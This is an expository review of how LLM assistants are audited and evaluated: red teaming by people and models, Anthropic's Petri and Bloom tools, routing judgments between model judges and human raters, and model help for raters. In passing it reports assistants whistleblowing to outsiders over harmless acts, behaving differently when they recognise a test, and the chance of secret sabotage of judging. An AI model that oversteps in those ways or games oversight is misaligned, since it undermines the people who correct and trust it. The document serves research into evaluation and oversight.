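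A person using AdaTest could influence GPT-3 only by choosing which tests to keep. Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, added a box where users could type requests in plain language, such as for sentences about friendship. They also added a map of the topics, showing the passes and failures in each, and a "Not sure" label for people whose standards were still forming. Six researchers who had studied algorithms' effects on society for more than seven years tried the prototype. Rastogi and colleagues turned the researchers' strategies into five request templates, one of which asks for a test in a chosen style on a chosen subject.

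Six practitioners from a large technology company then used AdaTest++ for half an hour each. Three looked for bias about people's identities in a sentiment classifier. The other three looked for false answers from a question-answering bot that ran on GPT-3, which also wrote the suggested tests. On average, each person found 27.6 failures in the classifier or 19.6 in the bot, about 0.8 a minute overall. AdaTest's users had found between 0.6 and 2 a minute, but they were given a narrow topic and starting tests. So the extra control did not clearly speed up the search, though the practitioners' failures covered 26 topics. The classifier labelled "He was born into a poor family" as negative, and the bot told one tester that there was no scientific proof that the Earth is round.

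GPT-3 wrote 80% of the tests that exposed failures in the classifier and 64% of those that exposed failures in the bot. People were better at deciding which tests to ask for. At first they drew on their own lives. One tester saw a child's maths textbook nearby and tried the bot on arithmetic. They also worked out why a failure had happened and applied the explanation to other subjects. One tester suspected that the classifier mislabelled any explanation of a stigmatised situation as negative. The tester asked GPT-3 for explanatory sentences that mentioned a criminal history, found eight failures, and then tried the same idea on religion. The study observed people at work and had no comparison group.

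Testers also made mistakes that a model could have helped them avoid. Two believed the bot couldn't do simple arithmetic and didn't save the sums it got right. Another asked for sentences showing bias against Mormons but not for neutral sentences about Mormons, which would have shown whether just mentioning Mormons was enough to affect the label. A tool could suggest such counterexamples automatically.

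Testers used the "Not sure" label more often for the bot, on an average of 6.3 tests each, than for the classifier, on 1.6. One such test asked for the most popular skiing destination, and the bot answered "the Alps". The testers had to decide whether a reasonable opinion stated as a fact counts as a failure.

### Red teaming by people and by models

Red teaming means trying to make a system fail in order to find its faults. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* by Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviews 38 exercises carried out by people and 190 automated methods. The exercises lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks, and the testers ranged from crowdworkers to licensed professionals. *Reality Check* (2025) points out that members of the public can reveal uses that experts don't anticipate and failures specific to a language or culture. But human testers are expensive,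 and long sessions with harmful material can distress them.

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated the search for failures. They prompted one model with just the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone, and it wrote half a million questions. They put these to a chatbot built on Gopher, a large model from DeepMind, and used a classifier to flag offensive replies. It flagged replies to 3.7% of the questions, or 18,444 failures.

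Nobody could check that many replies by hand, so the total depends heavily on the classifier. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless replies, nearly 5,000 of the 18,444 failures would be false alarms. People can find these by reading the flagged replies, but harmful replies that the classifier missed are harder to find because they're scattered among more than 480,000 others.

Perez and colleagues also trained the question-writing model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the classifier rated a reply likely offensive. The most aggressive version drew flagged replies with over 40% of its questions, but 78% of those questions contained the word "invisible", so most of them exploited the same weakness. The classifier both supplied the reward and measured the result, so some of the apparent success may have come from exploiting the classifier's mistakes.

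A version of the model that stayed closer to ordinary wording produced questions as difficult and varied as 2,598 written by paid human adversaries. The comparison favoured the model, which had been trained against this chatbot, whereas the people had written their questions for an earlier project. Among the human questions, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of the questions from any version of the model and 2.3% of the original half million. Compared with people, the model found more innocent-looking questions that led to offensive replies. The researchers concluded that the two approaches complement each other, although they did not test a combination.

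In *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026), a tester describes a persona, such as a yoga instructor or a political strategist, and a model rewrites test questions as that person might ask them. The tester can then edit the results. Eleven industry practitioners tried the tool, and the researchers found that working with the model made the practitioners' red teaming more effective overall and gave them ideas they would not have had alone. Eleven people are too few to show how large the benefit is. Testers who wrote in the first person were more reluctant to make harmful requests more harmful, so a persona at some distance from the tester may widen the search for failures.

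### Petri: exploring what a model might do

Automated tools can now test how an assistant behaves over a long conversation in which it uses software and makes decisions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released one called Petri in October 2025. A researcher writes a seed, a short plain-language instruction to explore a situation. An auditor model turns the seed into a scenario and plays every part except the assistant's, writing the user's messages and making up the results when the assistant opens a file or sends an email. It can also rewind the conversation and try another approach. A judge model then scores the transcript for deception, flattery of the user and other behaviours, so that researchers can quickly find the most worrying conversations.

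The first release used 111 seeds to test 14 models. Anthropic says the tool is most valuable when researchers combine its scores with careful reading. For example, some assistants, working as agents in fictional companies, tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders. When researchers varied the scenarios, the assistants sometimes did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that the models may have been following a familiar story about whistleblowers more than trying to prevent harm, a possibility that the original scores alone gave no reason to suspect.

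Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes how its researchers develop seeds. They collect ideas from real incidents, other research and colleagues, draft rough instructions, and try them on a few models. They then read the transcripts to check whether the auditor behaved as intended, and revise the seed if it did not. The January 2026 release brought the library to 181 seeds. Two auditor models ran every seed on each assistant, producing 362 transcripts per assistant. Judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each scored every transcript, though judges from different companies can still miss the same problems.

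At ten minutes per transcript, reading all 362 would take about 60 hours for each assistant. Researchers who read only the transcripts the judges scored as most concerning would miss failures in the rest. Reading a random sample of the low-scoring transcripts would give them some idea of how many failures the judges missed.

Assistants may also recognise a test and behave better than they would in ordinary use. Anthropic tried two remedies: using a model to send implausible messages back to the auditor for rewriting, and revising the seeds by hand. On Claude models, the rewriting reduced signs that the assistant recognised the test by a median of 37.2%, the revised seeds by 21.7%, and both together by 47.3%. These figures cover only suspicions that the assistant stated in words.

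After these changes, several assistants also took fewer drastic actions that nobody had requested. Researchers read the transcripts that the judges had scored and concluded that the drop probably came from a weaker test rather than better behaviour. The more realistic scenarios hid the opportunity to misbehave so well that some assistants never noticed it.

Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute made it a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. In 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that others would see its results as neutral. Petri's third version has an add-on that runs tests with the instructions and surrounding software that an assistant has in real use, so the auditor has less to invent. This version also integrates Bloom, which Anthropic had published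 separately.

### Bloom: measuring a behaviour already in view

Petri is meant to find unexpected behaviour, and Bloom to measure how often a known behaviour occurs. In *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), a researcher first describes the behaviour in writing, with example transcripts if available. One model expands the description into an account of what to look for. Another devises scenarios likely to bring out the behaviour, and a third acts them out with the assistant. A judge then scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The main result is the percentage of conversations that score at least 7.

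The researchers say the most hands-on work comes before the full run, when a person generates a few sample conversations and checks whether they show the intended behaviour. For the assistant that answered the warfarin question, a pharmacist might describe the behaviour as "gives correct facts about a drug but ignores an interaction the user has asked about". If the samples mostly showed wrong doses, the pharmacist would need to rewrite the description before trusting any percentage from the full run.

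Gupta and colleagues checked the judge by labelling 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and comparing their scores with those of 11 models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean that it ranked the transcripts exactly as the people did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed at 0.75. Agreement was best for very low and very high scores, which helps because Bloom mainly reports whether a score passes a threshold.

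This is encouraging, but with only 40 transcripts, sampling error alone means the true correlation for Opus 4.1 could be anywhere from about 0.74 to 0.93. The labels also came from the tool's developers, who had refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of these same two Claude models. A team using Bloom for drug interactions would need its own labels, because a judge that reliably detects flattery may still miss a dangerous combination of medicines.

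Gupta and colleagues also tested the whole process on planted behaviours. They instructed models to show ten odd traits, hid those instructions from the model running the conversations and from the judge, and compared the results with those for ordinary versions of the same models. Bloom clearly separated the two versions for nine traits. The exception was self-promotion. In the transcripts, the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the altered one. Planted traits are probably easier to find than natural faults, because the instructions make a model show them consistently.

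The choice of testing model can matter as much as the choice of judge. When an assistant was altered to become increasingly peppy, its score differed from the ordinary model's by only one point on the ten-point scale when GPT-5 ran the conversations, compared with about six points when the other testing models did. A low rate can therefore mean either that the assistant behaves well or that the tester was bad at drawing out the behaviour. For this reason, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, the documentation for the current version, tells users to cite results with the full settings that produced them.

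### The person who writes the instructions shapes the result

People write little when they use Petri and Bloom, but what they write has a large influence. Feffer and colleagues measured this influence by changing only the instructions given to an automated attacker. They took five sets of instructions that organisations had written for human red teamers and had a model adapt each set to three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. The attacker used each of the 45 resulting versions to make 100 attacks on each of five models, or 22,500 in all, and a model judged which attacks succeeded.

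The kind of harm named in the instructions changed the odds that an attack succeeded by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for switching to a different target model. The most specific instructions succeeded most often for psychological harm (22.7% of attacks, against 20.7% for the broadest) but least often for physical harm (12.5% against 14.6%). They did worse on physical harm partly because they produced explicit requests that the broader instructions did not, and a heavily guarded model refused those requests.

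Instructions that included examples succeeded 21.7% of the time, compared with 14.4% for those without. Instructions that defined the harm succeeded 15.1% of the time, compared with 18.7% for those that didn't. These two results are weaker evidence because the examples and definitions were part of the original five texts, which also differed in other ways. The main findings held when a stronger model did the attacking.

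An evaluator who finds few failures should try different seed instructions before concluding that the assistant is safe. Two people could write these independently, ideally people with different knowledge, such as a pharmacist and someone who takes warfarin. If their instructions lead to different failures, the search is far from complete.

### People alone, models alone, and both

A fair comparison would have people alone, models alone, and people working with models test the same assistant on the same budget. No published study appears to have done this for a current assistant. The largest comparison of people and automation is *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), which covers 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges on a site where people practise breaking language models. Automated attempts succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. But users chose their own methods,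 and the 5.2% who used automation may have been more skilled than the rest, or may have automated the challenges that suited it. The paper recommends that people devise the strategy and programs carry it out, which is plausible, but its comparison doesn't test that combination.

*AutoRedTeamer* (2025) comes closer to a three-way comparison. Its automated system draws on a library of attack methods, and the researchers varied where those methods came from. Attacks succeeded 75% of the time with only methods developed by people, 78% with only methods proposed by a model, and 82% or 86% with both (the paper's table and text differ). Adding the human methods to the model's therefore raised the success rate by only 4 to 8 percentage points. The human methods were a fixed set of existing ones, so the experiment can't show what people would add by watching the results and changing direction, as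 the AdaTest++ testers did.

There is less evidence on variety. AdaTest roughly doubled the range of one translator's tests. An automated search can narrow to a single theme, as Perez and colleagues' most aggressive model did. A person reading the results would quickly notice this, but nobody seems to have measured how much variety human review adds.

None of these comparisons measure severity. In a success rate, a rude reply counts as much as advice to stop taking warfarin, so a method that finds fifty rude replies looks better than one that finds a single dangerous answer. Bloom's ten-point score doesn't solve this, because it measures how strongly a behaviour appears, not how much harm it would do. In a future comparison, clinicians or other specialists could grade the harm in a random sample of failures from each method, without knowing which method found them.

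## Splitting the judging between people and models

A search for failures can produce ten thousand answers to judge when the evaluator can only afford to have people read one thousand. A common plan is to have a model judge label every answer and give each label a confidence, which is its estimate of the chance that the label is right. The evaluator keeps the labels with confidence above a chosen threshold and has human raters relabel the rest. Researchers call this routing, or sometimes "hybridization".

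### When routing raises accuracy

Routing changes labels only on the items that go to people, so any gain has to come from those items. Suppose the judge passes on a share s of the items. Its overall accuracy is (1 − s) times its accuracy on the items it keeps, plus s times its accuracy on the items it passes on. When raters take over, their accuracy on the passed-on items replaces the model's, and nothing else changes. The difference between the two totals gives the formula:

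Joint accuracy = model accuracy + s × (human accuracy − model accuracy, both on the items passed on)

Suppose a model judge labels 900 of 1,000 answers correctly, and the 100 it is least sure about go to human raters. The judge got 60 of those 100 right, so the raters improve the total only if they get more than 60 right. If they get 70 right, the total rises to 910, even if they would have got only 800 right on the full set. If they get 55 right, it falls to 895. Perfect raters would raise it only to 940, because 60 of the judge's 100 mistakes were on answers it kept.

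For people and the model together to beat either alone (complementarity), people must be better judges than the model on the items that the threshold selects, though not necessarily in general.

### A gain in fact-checking

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found such a gain at Google DeepMind. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences was accurate. The sentences came from answers that Gemini, Google's assistant, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters trained in fact-checking labelled each sentence, and their majority verdict became the reference label.

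The model judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on fact-checks written by people. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations and rated each claim before rating the sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded any run in the wrong format, which left about 33. The majority verdict became the label, and the share of runs that agreed with it became the confidence. Sentences with a confidence below 0.62 went to people. With 33 valid runs, that meant any sentence on which fewer than 21 runs agreed.

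The raters were 475 people from Prolific, a website that recruits study participants, and the researchers had not selected them for skill at fact-checking. Each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average. The majority of these ratings was right 80.6% of the time over the full set, while the model was right 87.7% of the time. On the 280 sentences below the threshold, though, the model was right only 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. The formula gives:

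87.7% + (280 / 1,918) × (71.3% − 60.5%) = 87.7% + 1.6% = 89.3%

The gain was about 30 more correct labels. The 280 sentences needed about 1,540 ratings, and the raters averaged 25 an hour, so each extra correct label took about two hours of human work. That would be little time for catching dangerous medical advice but a lot for most other errors. Raters also had no chance to correct about 125 of the model's 236 errors, because those were on sentences the threshold left to the model.

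The researchers chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which somewhat inflates the result. But a range of thresholds below 0.74 also produced a gain, so it did not depend on choosing one particular value. In a later round, raters from the same pool, by then more practised, labelled the sentences again, and the same threshold gave 90.3%. That implies the human majority was right on about 78% of the 280 sentences. This round tested the threshold only on new ratings, because the sentences and the model's verdicts were the same as before.

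### Almost no gain across nine sources

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried routing on much more varied work. Rishub Jain, a joint first author of the DeepMind study, also directed this one. The 1,886 items came from nine sources and included web-search questions, logic puzzles, graduate-level science, comprehension questions on long stories, and conversations in which an assistant might be deceiving someone. People judged an assistant's behaviour only in the conversations. For the other items, people and the model had to find the right answer themselves, which can be harder than recognising a wrong one.

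The model was GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. It answered each item 20 times and gave its confidence each time. Its most common answer became its label, and the researchers averaged the confidence it gave with that answer. More than 420 people from Prolific supplied the human answers, and the label for each item was the majority answer from up to three people. Participants could consult AI tools but not rely on them exclusively, so some of the human answers may contain a model's mistakes.

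Xu and colleagues left out one source because the model already scored 98.3% on it. They used 40% of the remaining items to adjust the confidence scores and choose thresholds, then tested the result on the other 952 items. This was fairer than choosing and testing a threshold on the same items. On the test items, the model alone was right 68.9% of the time, people were right 49.9% of the time, and the best routing rules were right 69.3% of the time.

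A gain of 0.4 points on 952 items is about four items, three of them web-search questions and one a graduate science question. Accuracy on the web-search questions rose from 86.7% to 88.3%, nearly the same starting point and gain as in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking. Three items are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the idea that ordinary people with a search engine can help with fact-checking even when they can't help with science or puzzles.

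The study was too small to establish whether routing helped. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,500 items to detect a gain like the one at DeepMind, but they tested on 952. They estimated a 5.4% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.4 points, barely above the test's 5% false-positive rate.

The gain was small partly because people were seldom right when the model was wrong. The model got 31.1% of the test items wrong, but the items it got wrong and the human majority got right made up only 8.9% of the test. If people's success had been unrelated to the model's, that share would have been about 15.5% (31.1% × 49.9%). Many of the items the model got wrong were also hard for people. Perfect routing could still have raised accuracy to about 78%.

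The other reason was that the model's confidence did not identify the items where people could help. The researchers looked separately at the items on which the model was least confident, 122 of which were in the test set. The table shows the formula's results for that group and for the DeepMind sentences.

| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Items tested | 1,918 | 952 |
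| Low-confidence items | 280 (14.6%) | 122 (12.8%) |
| Model accuracy on them | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| Human majority accuracy on them | 71.3% | 35.2% |
| Effect of sending them all to people | +1.6 points | −0.3 points |

Sending all 122 items to people would have made the results slightly worse. Xu and colleagues avoided this by setting separate thresholds for different sources and by trying rules that also considered the person's confidence. One rule used the human answer only if the person was confident and the model was not. Another used whichever answer had the higher confidence, which saves no labour because a person must answer every item. The best-performing rules used the model's answer for at least 93% of the items.

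### Calibrated confidence can still be useless

A judge's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the judge is right, so that labels given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Routing items between models and people also requires discrimination, meaning that wrong labels tend to get lower confidence than right ones. A judge that is right on 69% of items and reports 69% confidence in every label is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to choose which items to send to a person.

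A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct label has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. An evaluator can correct poor calibration with a sample of human labels, for example by lowering every stated 90% to 75%. This barely changes the ranking of items, so it can't fix poor discrimination.

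Xu and colleagues compared 39 ways of computing or adjusting the model's confidence. On 191 items from eight sources, the best had an AUROC of 0.81. Part of that score may come from the model being less confident on the harder sources, and an evaluator could have accounted for differences between sources without any confidence score. On 306 transcripts from the three deception sources, no method had an AUROC above 0.523. One of these sources, SHADE-Arena, tests whether a judge notices an assistant secretly sabotaging a routine job. The model was wrong on about 40% of the SHADE-Arena transcripts while remaining highly confident.

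Confident mistakes matter most when safety is at stake. A judge that overlooks the warfarin in a question about ibuprofen can still be confident in its verdict, and routing by confidence would then keep the answer from the pharmacist who could have caught the problem. A simple remedy is to send every question about blood thinners to a pharmacist, however confident the judge is. People should also check a random sample of the confident labels, as with Petri's low-scoring transcripts.

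Some evidence supports routing by subject. In one set of conversations, a supposed tutor secretly tried to get the user to do something unsafe. People caught social manipulation that the model missed, such as steering the user towards revealing a researcher's email address, while the model caught technical threats that people missed, such as suspicious links. All 12 web-search questions that people got right and the model got wrong required looking up only one fact. Xu and colleagues noticed these patterns after seeing the answers and did not test a routing rule based on them, so the patterns may not hold on new items.

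### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

An evaluator may care less about the average gain than about how many of the model's unchecked labels are wrong. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) showed how to choose a confidence threshold that limits this error rate. The judge model compares two answers and predicts which one people would prefer. The evaluator first collects human preferences on a small calibration sample (500 pairs in the paper's test on summaries). The evaluator then starts with a very high threshold, lowers it step by step, and counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the pairs where its confidence is above the threshold.

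The observed rate of disagreement could be low by luck, so the method uses an upper limit on the true rate. Suppose the target is at most 10% disagreement. If 100 pairs lie above the threshold and the judge disagrees on five, the upper limit at 90% certainty is about 9.1%, so the threshold is acceptable. With one disagreement in 20 pairs, the observed rate is also 5%, but the limit is about 18%, so the threshold fails. The evaluator stops at the last threshold before the limit exceeds the target.

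The judge still needs a useful confidence score, because a poor one would leave most pairs unjudged. Jung and colleagues found that models overestimated how often people would agree with them. To correct for this, they prompted the judge several times, each time with a few example preferences from a different annotator, and averaged the results. Disagreement among these simulated annotators lowered the confidence score.

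In the summary test, the target was 90% agreement with people. A simple rule, accepting GPT-4-turbo's verdict whenever it reported at least 90% confidence, met the target in only 42% of 1,000 random splits of the data. The new method met it in 90.8% but judged 55.7% of the pairs, compared with 89.6% for the simple rule. On a set of real chatbot conversations, the new method kept agreement above 80% while judging 79.1% of the pairs. Small, cheap models judged most of these, and GPT-4 judged only the pairs where their confidence was too low. People would still have to judge the remaining fifth, and an 80% guarantee allows up to one in five accepted verdicts to differ from the human majority.

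*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) accepts more verdicts than Jung and colleagues' test because it guarantees the error rate only on average over many possible calibration samples, so an evaluator with an unlucky sample may exceed the target. With a target of 10% errors, each correct verdict in the calibration sample adds 0.1 to a total and each wrong one subtracts 0.9. A threshold passes if the total ends at 1 or more. With 100 accepted verdicts, this allows nine errors (9.1 − 8.1 = 1.0), whereas Jung and colleagues' test allows five at the same target and 90% certainty.

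The confidence score also accounts for position bias. The method shows the judge the two answers in both orders and averages its preferences. If the judge gives answer A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first but only 30% when A comes second, the average is 60% and the method treats the verdict as uncertain. In tests on three sets of human preferences, with open models of up to 70 billion parameters as judges, the error rate among accepted verdicts was 9.7 to 9.9%, against the 10% target. The method accepted up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as simpler methods at the same error limit.

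Both guarantees assume that the calibration sample resembles the items that come later. A new version of the assistant or a new group of users can break this assumption, and the evaluator would then need fresh human labels. The guarantees also apply only to the accepted verdicts as a whole. A judge could keep its overall error rate under 10% while misjudging a third of the answers about drug interactions, if such answers were rare. Both teams also left out pairs that people had called ties, which an evaluator can't do before people have judged the pairs.

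Several papers from August 2026 extend these methods. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* adds a second kind of evaluation for uncertain items before the judge abstains, which leaves fewer items for people. The method needs access to the judge's internal probabilities, so it doesn't work with some commercial models. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* covers panels of judges, and *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* covers choices among more than two answers.

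### Learning where to send each item

A confidence threshold takes into account only how likely the model is to be wrong. "Learning to defer", a line of research that began before today's assistants, trains the router to send an item to a person when doing so should improve the result. This matches the formula better, since an item that is hard for everyone is not worth a person's time. But the training needs items with both human and model labels, and people's accuracy can change. On the 280 low-confidence sentences at DeepMind, the accuracy of individual unaided raters rose from 67.3% to 74.1% between two rounds, so a router trained on the earlier ratings would have underestimated the later raters' accuracy.

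*The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a learned system for labelling items in an online shopping business. It estimates which items a model can label with a quick answer, which are likely to benefit from longer reasoning, and which neither method labels reliably. People label the unreliable items, and their labels help improve the prompts and the router. The business can therefore start with a fixed budget for human review instead of first collecting a large labelled test set.

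The evaluation of this router assumes human review is always correct, which makes routing look better than it is. Under the same assumption, the 280 DeepMind sentences would have appeared to add 5.8 points instead of 1.6. A team can avoid this by having reviewers with more expertise label a sample of the items passed to people, then scoring the ordinary raters against those labels.

*Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) covers the related decision of whether to consult another model at all. A particular judge may be worth consulting only on certain items, such as those where the judges so far disagree. Another model may also add almost nothing after the first few verdicts, as the correlated errors of the nine-judge panel would suggest.

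### Will people keep adding accuracy?

Much stronger models than Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini now exist, but nobody has published the same experiments with them. Suppose a better judge got 75% of the 280 DeepMind sentences right. By the formula, giving those sentences to the original raters, who got 71.3% right, would lower overall accuracy by about half a point, while giving them to the practised raters, who got 78% right, would still raise it by about as much. But a better judge would be unsure about different and probably harder sentences, where people might do worse too.

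Jain left DeepMind in 2026 and co-founded Sampura Research, a nonprofit with about $11 million in grants and pledges, to pursue this question. Deccan Chronicle's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026) presents Sampura as a response to companies that use AI to oversee AI. Sampura plans to build judges that combine people and models, and to rank them publicly against people alone and models alone. Its founders accept that models alone may be the best judges. The small gain at DeepMind had discouraged some of Jain's colleagues, and the even smaller gain in the later study is the best evidence against his case.

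Jain and colleagues give several reasons to expect that people will remain useful. One is that models' abilities are uneven, so even a judge that is better overall may fail unexpectedly on some problems. The fact-checking result supports this for one model and one task. But people can help with those problems only if an evaluator finds them first, and in Xu and colleagues' study, confidence mostly failed to identify them.

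They also argue that people are right by definition about their own preferences. This is true when people judge for themselves, but a rater on Prolific is usually judging for another user, whose wishes a model might predict better than the rater can. The argument is more convincing for new situations, where a model has no record of what people want and someone has to ask them.

Their argument from trust is that people and models make different mistakes, so fooling both is harder than fooling one. A capable model might deliberately sabotage the judging, and an assistant trained to score well with a model judge may learn to exploit its mistakes. If this is right, some human checking would be worth paying for even where it slightly lowers accuracy on ordinary items. Neither routing study tested this, because neither included a judge that was trying to mislead or an assistant trained to fool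 one.

One critic, replying to an earlier online post also titled *Human-AI Complementarity*, argues that a plan that relies on making people more accurate is doomed, because people are not very consistent even in neutral conditions. Taking the majority of several ratings can partly correct for inconsistency, and at DeepMind it raised human accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. But a majority vote doesn't help with mistakes that most people share, and it multiplies the cost.

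Other critics doubt that a general ranking of judges can settle the matter. Reasonable people disagree about what counts as cultural bias or unhealthy dependence on a companion chatbot, so a leaderboard for such judgments may reward agreement with whoever wrote the reference labels. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, wants tests designed for particular uses, and compares them to drug trials, which test a medicine at one dose for one illness and type of patient. The existing results support her view, since the same routing method helped a little with web-search questions but not with most of the other tasks.

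Manifund's *Human-AI Complementarity for Identifying Harm*, a follow-up to Xu and colleagues' study, narrows the task in this way. It describes a plan to collect conversations in which people and models each identify harm less than 70% of the time, which leaves much more room for a gain than fact-checking did. The plan also selects for cases where models are weak, so a large gain there would be weak evidence of how much people could add to an ordinary evaluation.

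People may also be able to help without judging a whole answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2026) considers problems that span more fields than any one expert knows. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be able to rule out heart disease. Suppose each question has four options and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. If the model's answer is wrong, the expert has a one-in-three chance of rejecting it, so if experts reject 5% of the model's answers, about 15% are probably wrong. In the warfarin case, a pharmacist could likewise rule out ibuprofen without knowing the best treatment for a sore back.

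## Giving human raters help from a model

Routing sends people the items on which a model judge's confidence is lowest, and they judge those items without help. The model has often done useful work on those items, such as finding sources, even if its final label is unreliable. Rater assistance shows a person some of that work before they choose a label. The risk is that the person will repeat the model's mistakes instead of correcting them.

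### What a model can show a rater

Suppose a rater with no medical training has to decide whether the reply about warfarin and ibuprofen is safe. A model could search the web and list the results. It could quote and link to evidence from them, such as the sentence in a warfarin leaflet that warns against ibuprofen. It could add its reasoning that taking the two drugs together raises the risk of bleeding and that the reply omits this risk. It could suggest the label "unsafe", with or without a confidence score.

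A model can write a critique that lists faults in the reply, and the rater decides how serious they are. In a debate, the rater reads one argument that the reply is safe and another that it isn't. A model can also break the question into subtasks, such as checking whether ibuprofen interacts with anything the user takes and whether the reply mentions any interaction. The rater then answers only the parts on which the model has low confidence.

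Some kinds of help leave far more work to the rater than others. A rater has to read a quotation and work out what it implies, but can copy a suggested label in a second. If the model is usually right, copying is a sensible way to get through a long list. But the evaluator needs the rater's own judgment for the items on which the rater would have disagreed with the model.

### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

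A rater over-relies on a model by following it when it is wrong, and under-relies by ignoring it when it is right. Researchers can't observe either directly, so they infer both from accuracy. Jain and colleagues sorted items by whether the model's label was right. Where it was right, they measured under-reliance as the share of items that raters with help still got wrong. Where it was wrong, they compared raters with and without help, and counted over-reliance only if the help lowered accuracy.

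The comparison with unaided raters matters because items that a model gets wrong are often hard for people too. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, unaided raters were wrong on 38.5% of the sentences that the model got wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, uses a simpler measure. It counts any missed error as over-reliance and any needless doubt about a sound output as under-reliance. Because this measure counts people as over-reliant even if they would have missed the error without help, the two studies' figures aren't comparable. Jain and colleagues' measure of under-reliance has a similar flaw, since a rater who gets an item wrong despite good help may have read the help carefully and misunderstood it.

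### Ten groups of fact-checkers

Jain and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison of these forms of help, a set of ten parallel experiments on their fact-checking task. They divided raters from Prolific into ten separate groups of about 72. One group worked unaided, a second saw only the model's search results, and a third saw search results and quoted evidence. Six groups saw different combinations of the model's reasoning, labels and confidence. The last group saw a debate, with the model's best case that the sentence was accurate next to its best case that it was not. Everyone who had help also read several warnings that it could be misleading.

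The main analysis covers the 280 sentences that routing would pass to people, on which individual unaided raters (67.3%) were more accurate than the model that was helping the others (60.5%). (One caption in the paper gives 69.3% for the unaided raters, but only the lower figure fits the paper's own breakdown.)

Only quoted evidence clearly improved accuracy, raising it to 73.3%. Accuracy was 68.7% with search results alone and 64.9% with debate, neither significantly different from the unaided group's. The six combinations of reasoning, labels and confidence all scored slightly higher than the unaided group, but chance could explain the differences. These averages hide a difference between the sentences the model got right and those it got wrong.

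| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and suggested labels | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row. Reasoning and labels together helped raters most where the model was right and hurt them most where it was wrong. Adding a confidence score changed little, and raters also relied too much on a label shown with a confidence score but no reasoning. A label alone also lowered accuracy where the model was wrong, but that drop could have been due to chance. Evidence helped where the model was right and did no detectable harm where it was wrong. One likely reason is that a model can find the right passage but draw the wrong conclusion from it, and a rater who sees only the passage can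 still draw the right one.

The best form of help therefore depends on how often the model is right. Adding reasoning and labels to the evidence gains about 7 points on sentences the model gets right and loses about 19 on those it gets wrong. If those differences held on other sentences, the fuller help would be better only where the model was right more than about 74% of the time (19 / (19 + 6.7)), and routing mostly keeps such sentences away from people. An evaluator who tests forms of help on a whole dataset could easily pick the wrong one for the items people will receive. Jain and colleagues therefore advise testing the help and the routing together.

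The case against showing labels with reasoning is stronger than the case for showing evidence. Raters' over-reliance on labels with reasoning had a p-value below 0.001. The benefit of evidence had a p-value of 0.023, which is weak support because nine forms of help were tested, and a strict correction for nine comparisons would require about 0.006. Evidence was significantly better than only two of the other forms of help, debate and labels with confidence.

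Debate avoided over-reliance, but seemingly because it had no effect on the raters. They did no better when the model was right and no worse when it was wrong. They may have ignored the two arguments because together these were twice as long as any other form of help. Jain and colleagues point out that they hadn't trained the model to argue both sides, so this was a poor test of debate in general.

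Better pay did not eliminate over-reliance either. In a further test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Unaided raters then did better on the sentences that the model got wrong (67.1%, compared with 61.4% without the bonus). Raters who saw reasoning and labels still did significantly worse on those sentences than unaided raters with the same bonus. Every form of help also made raters slower.

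To find out what evidence adds to routing, the researchers repeated that condition with 264 raters and enough ratings per sentence to take a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining these votes with the model's labels for all the other sentences gave a total accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for routing to unaided raters and 87.7% for the model alone. Some of the two-point gain over unaided raters may be due to experience, because the 89.3% came from the first round, while people who had taken part in earlier rounds could join this one.

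### Practised raters gained nothing

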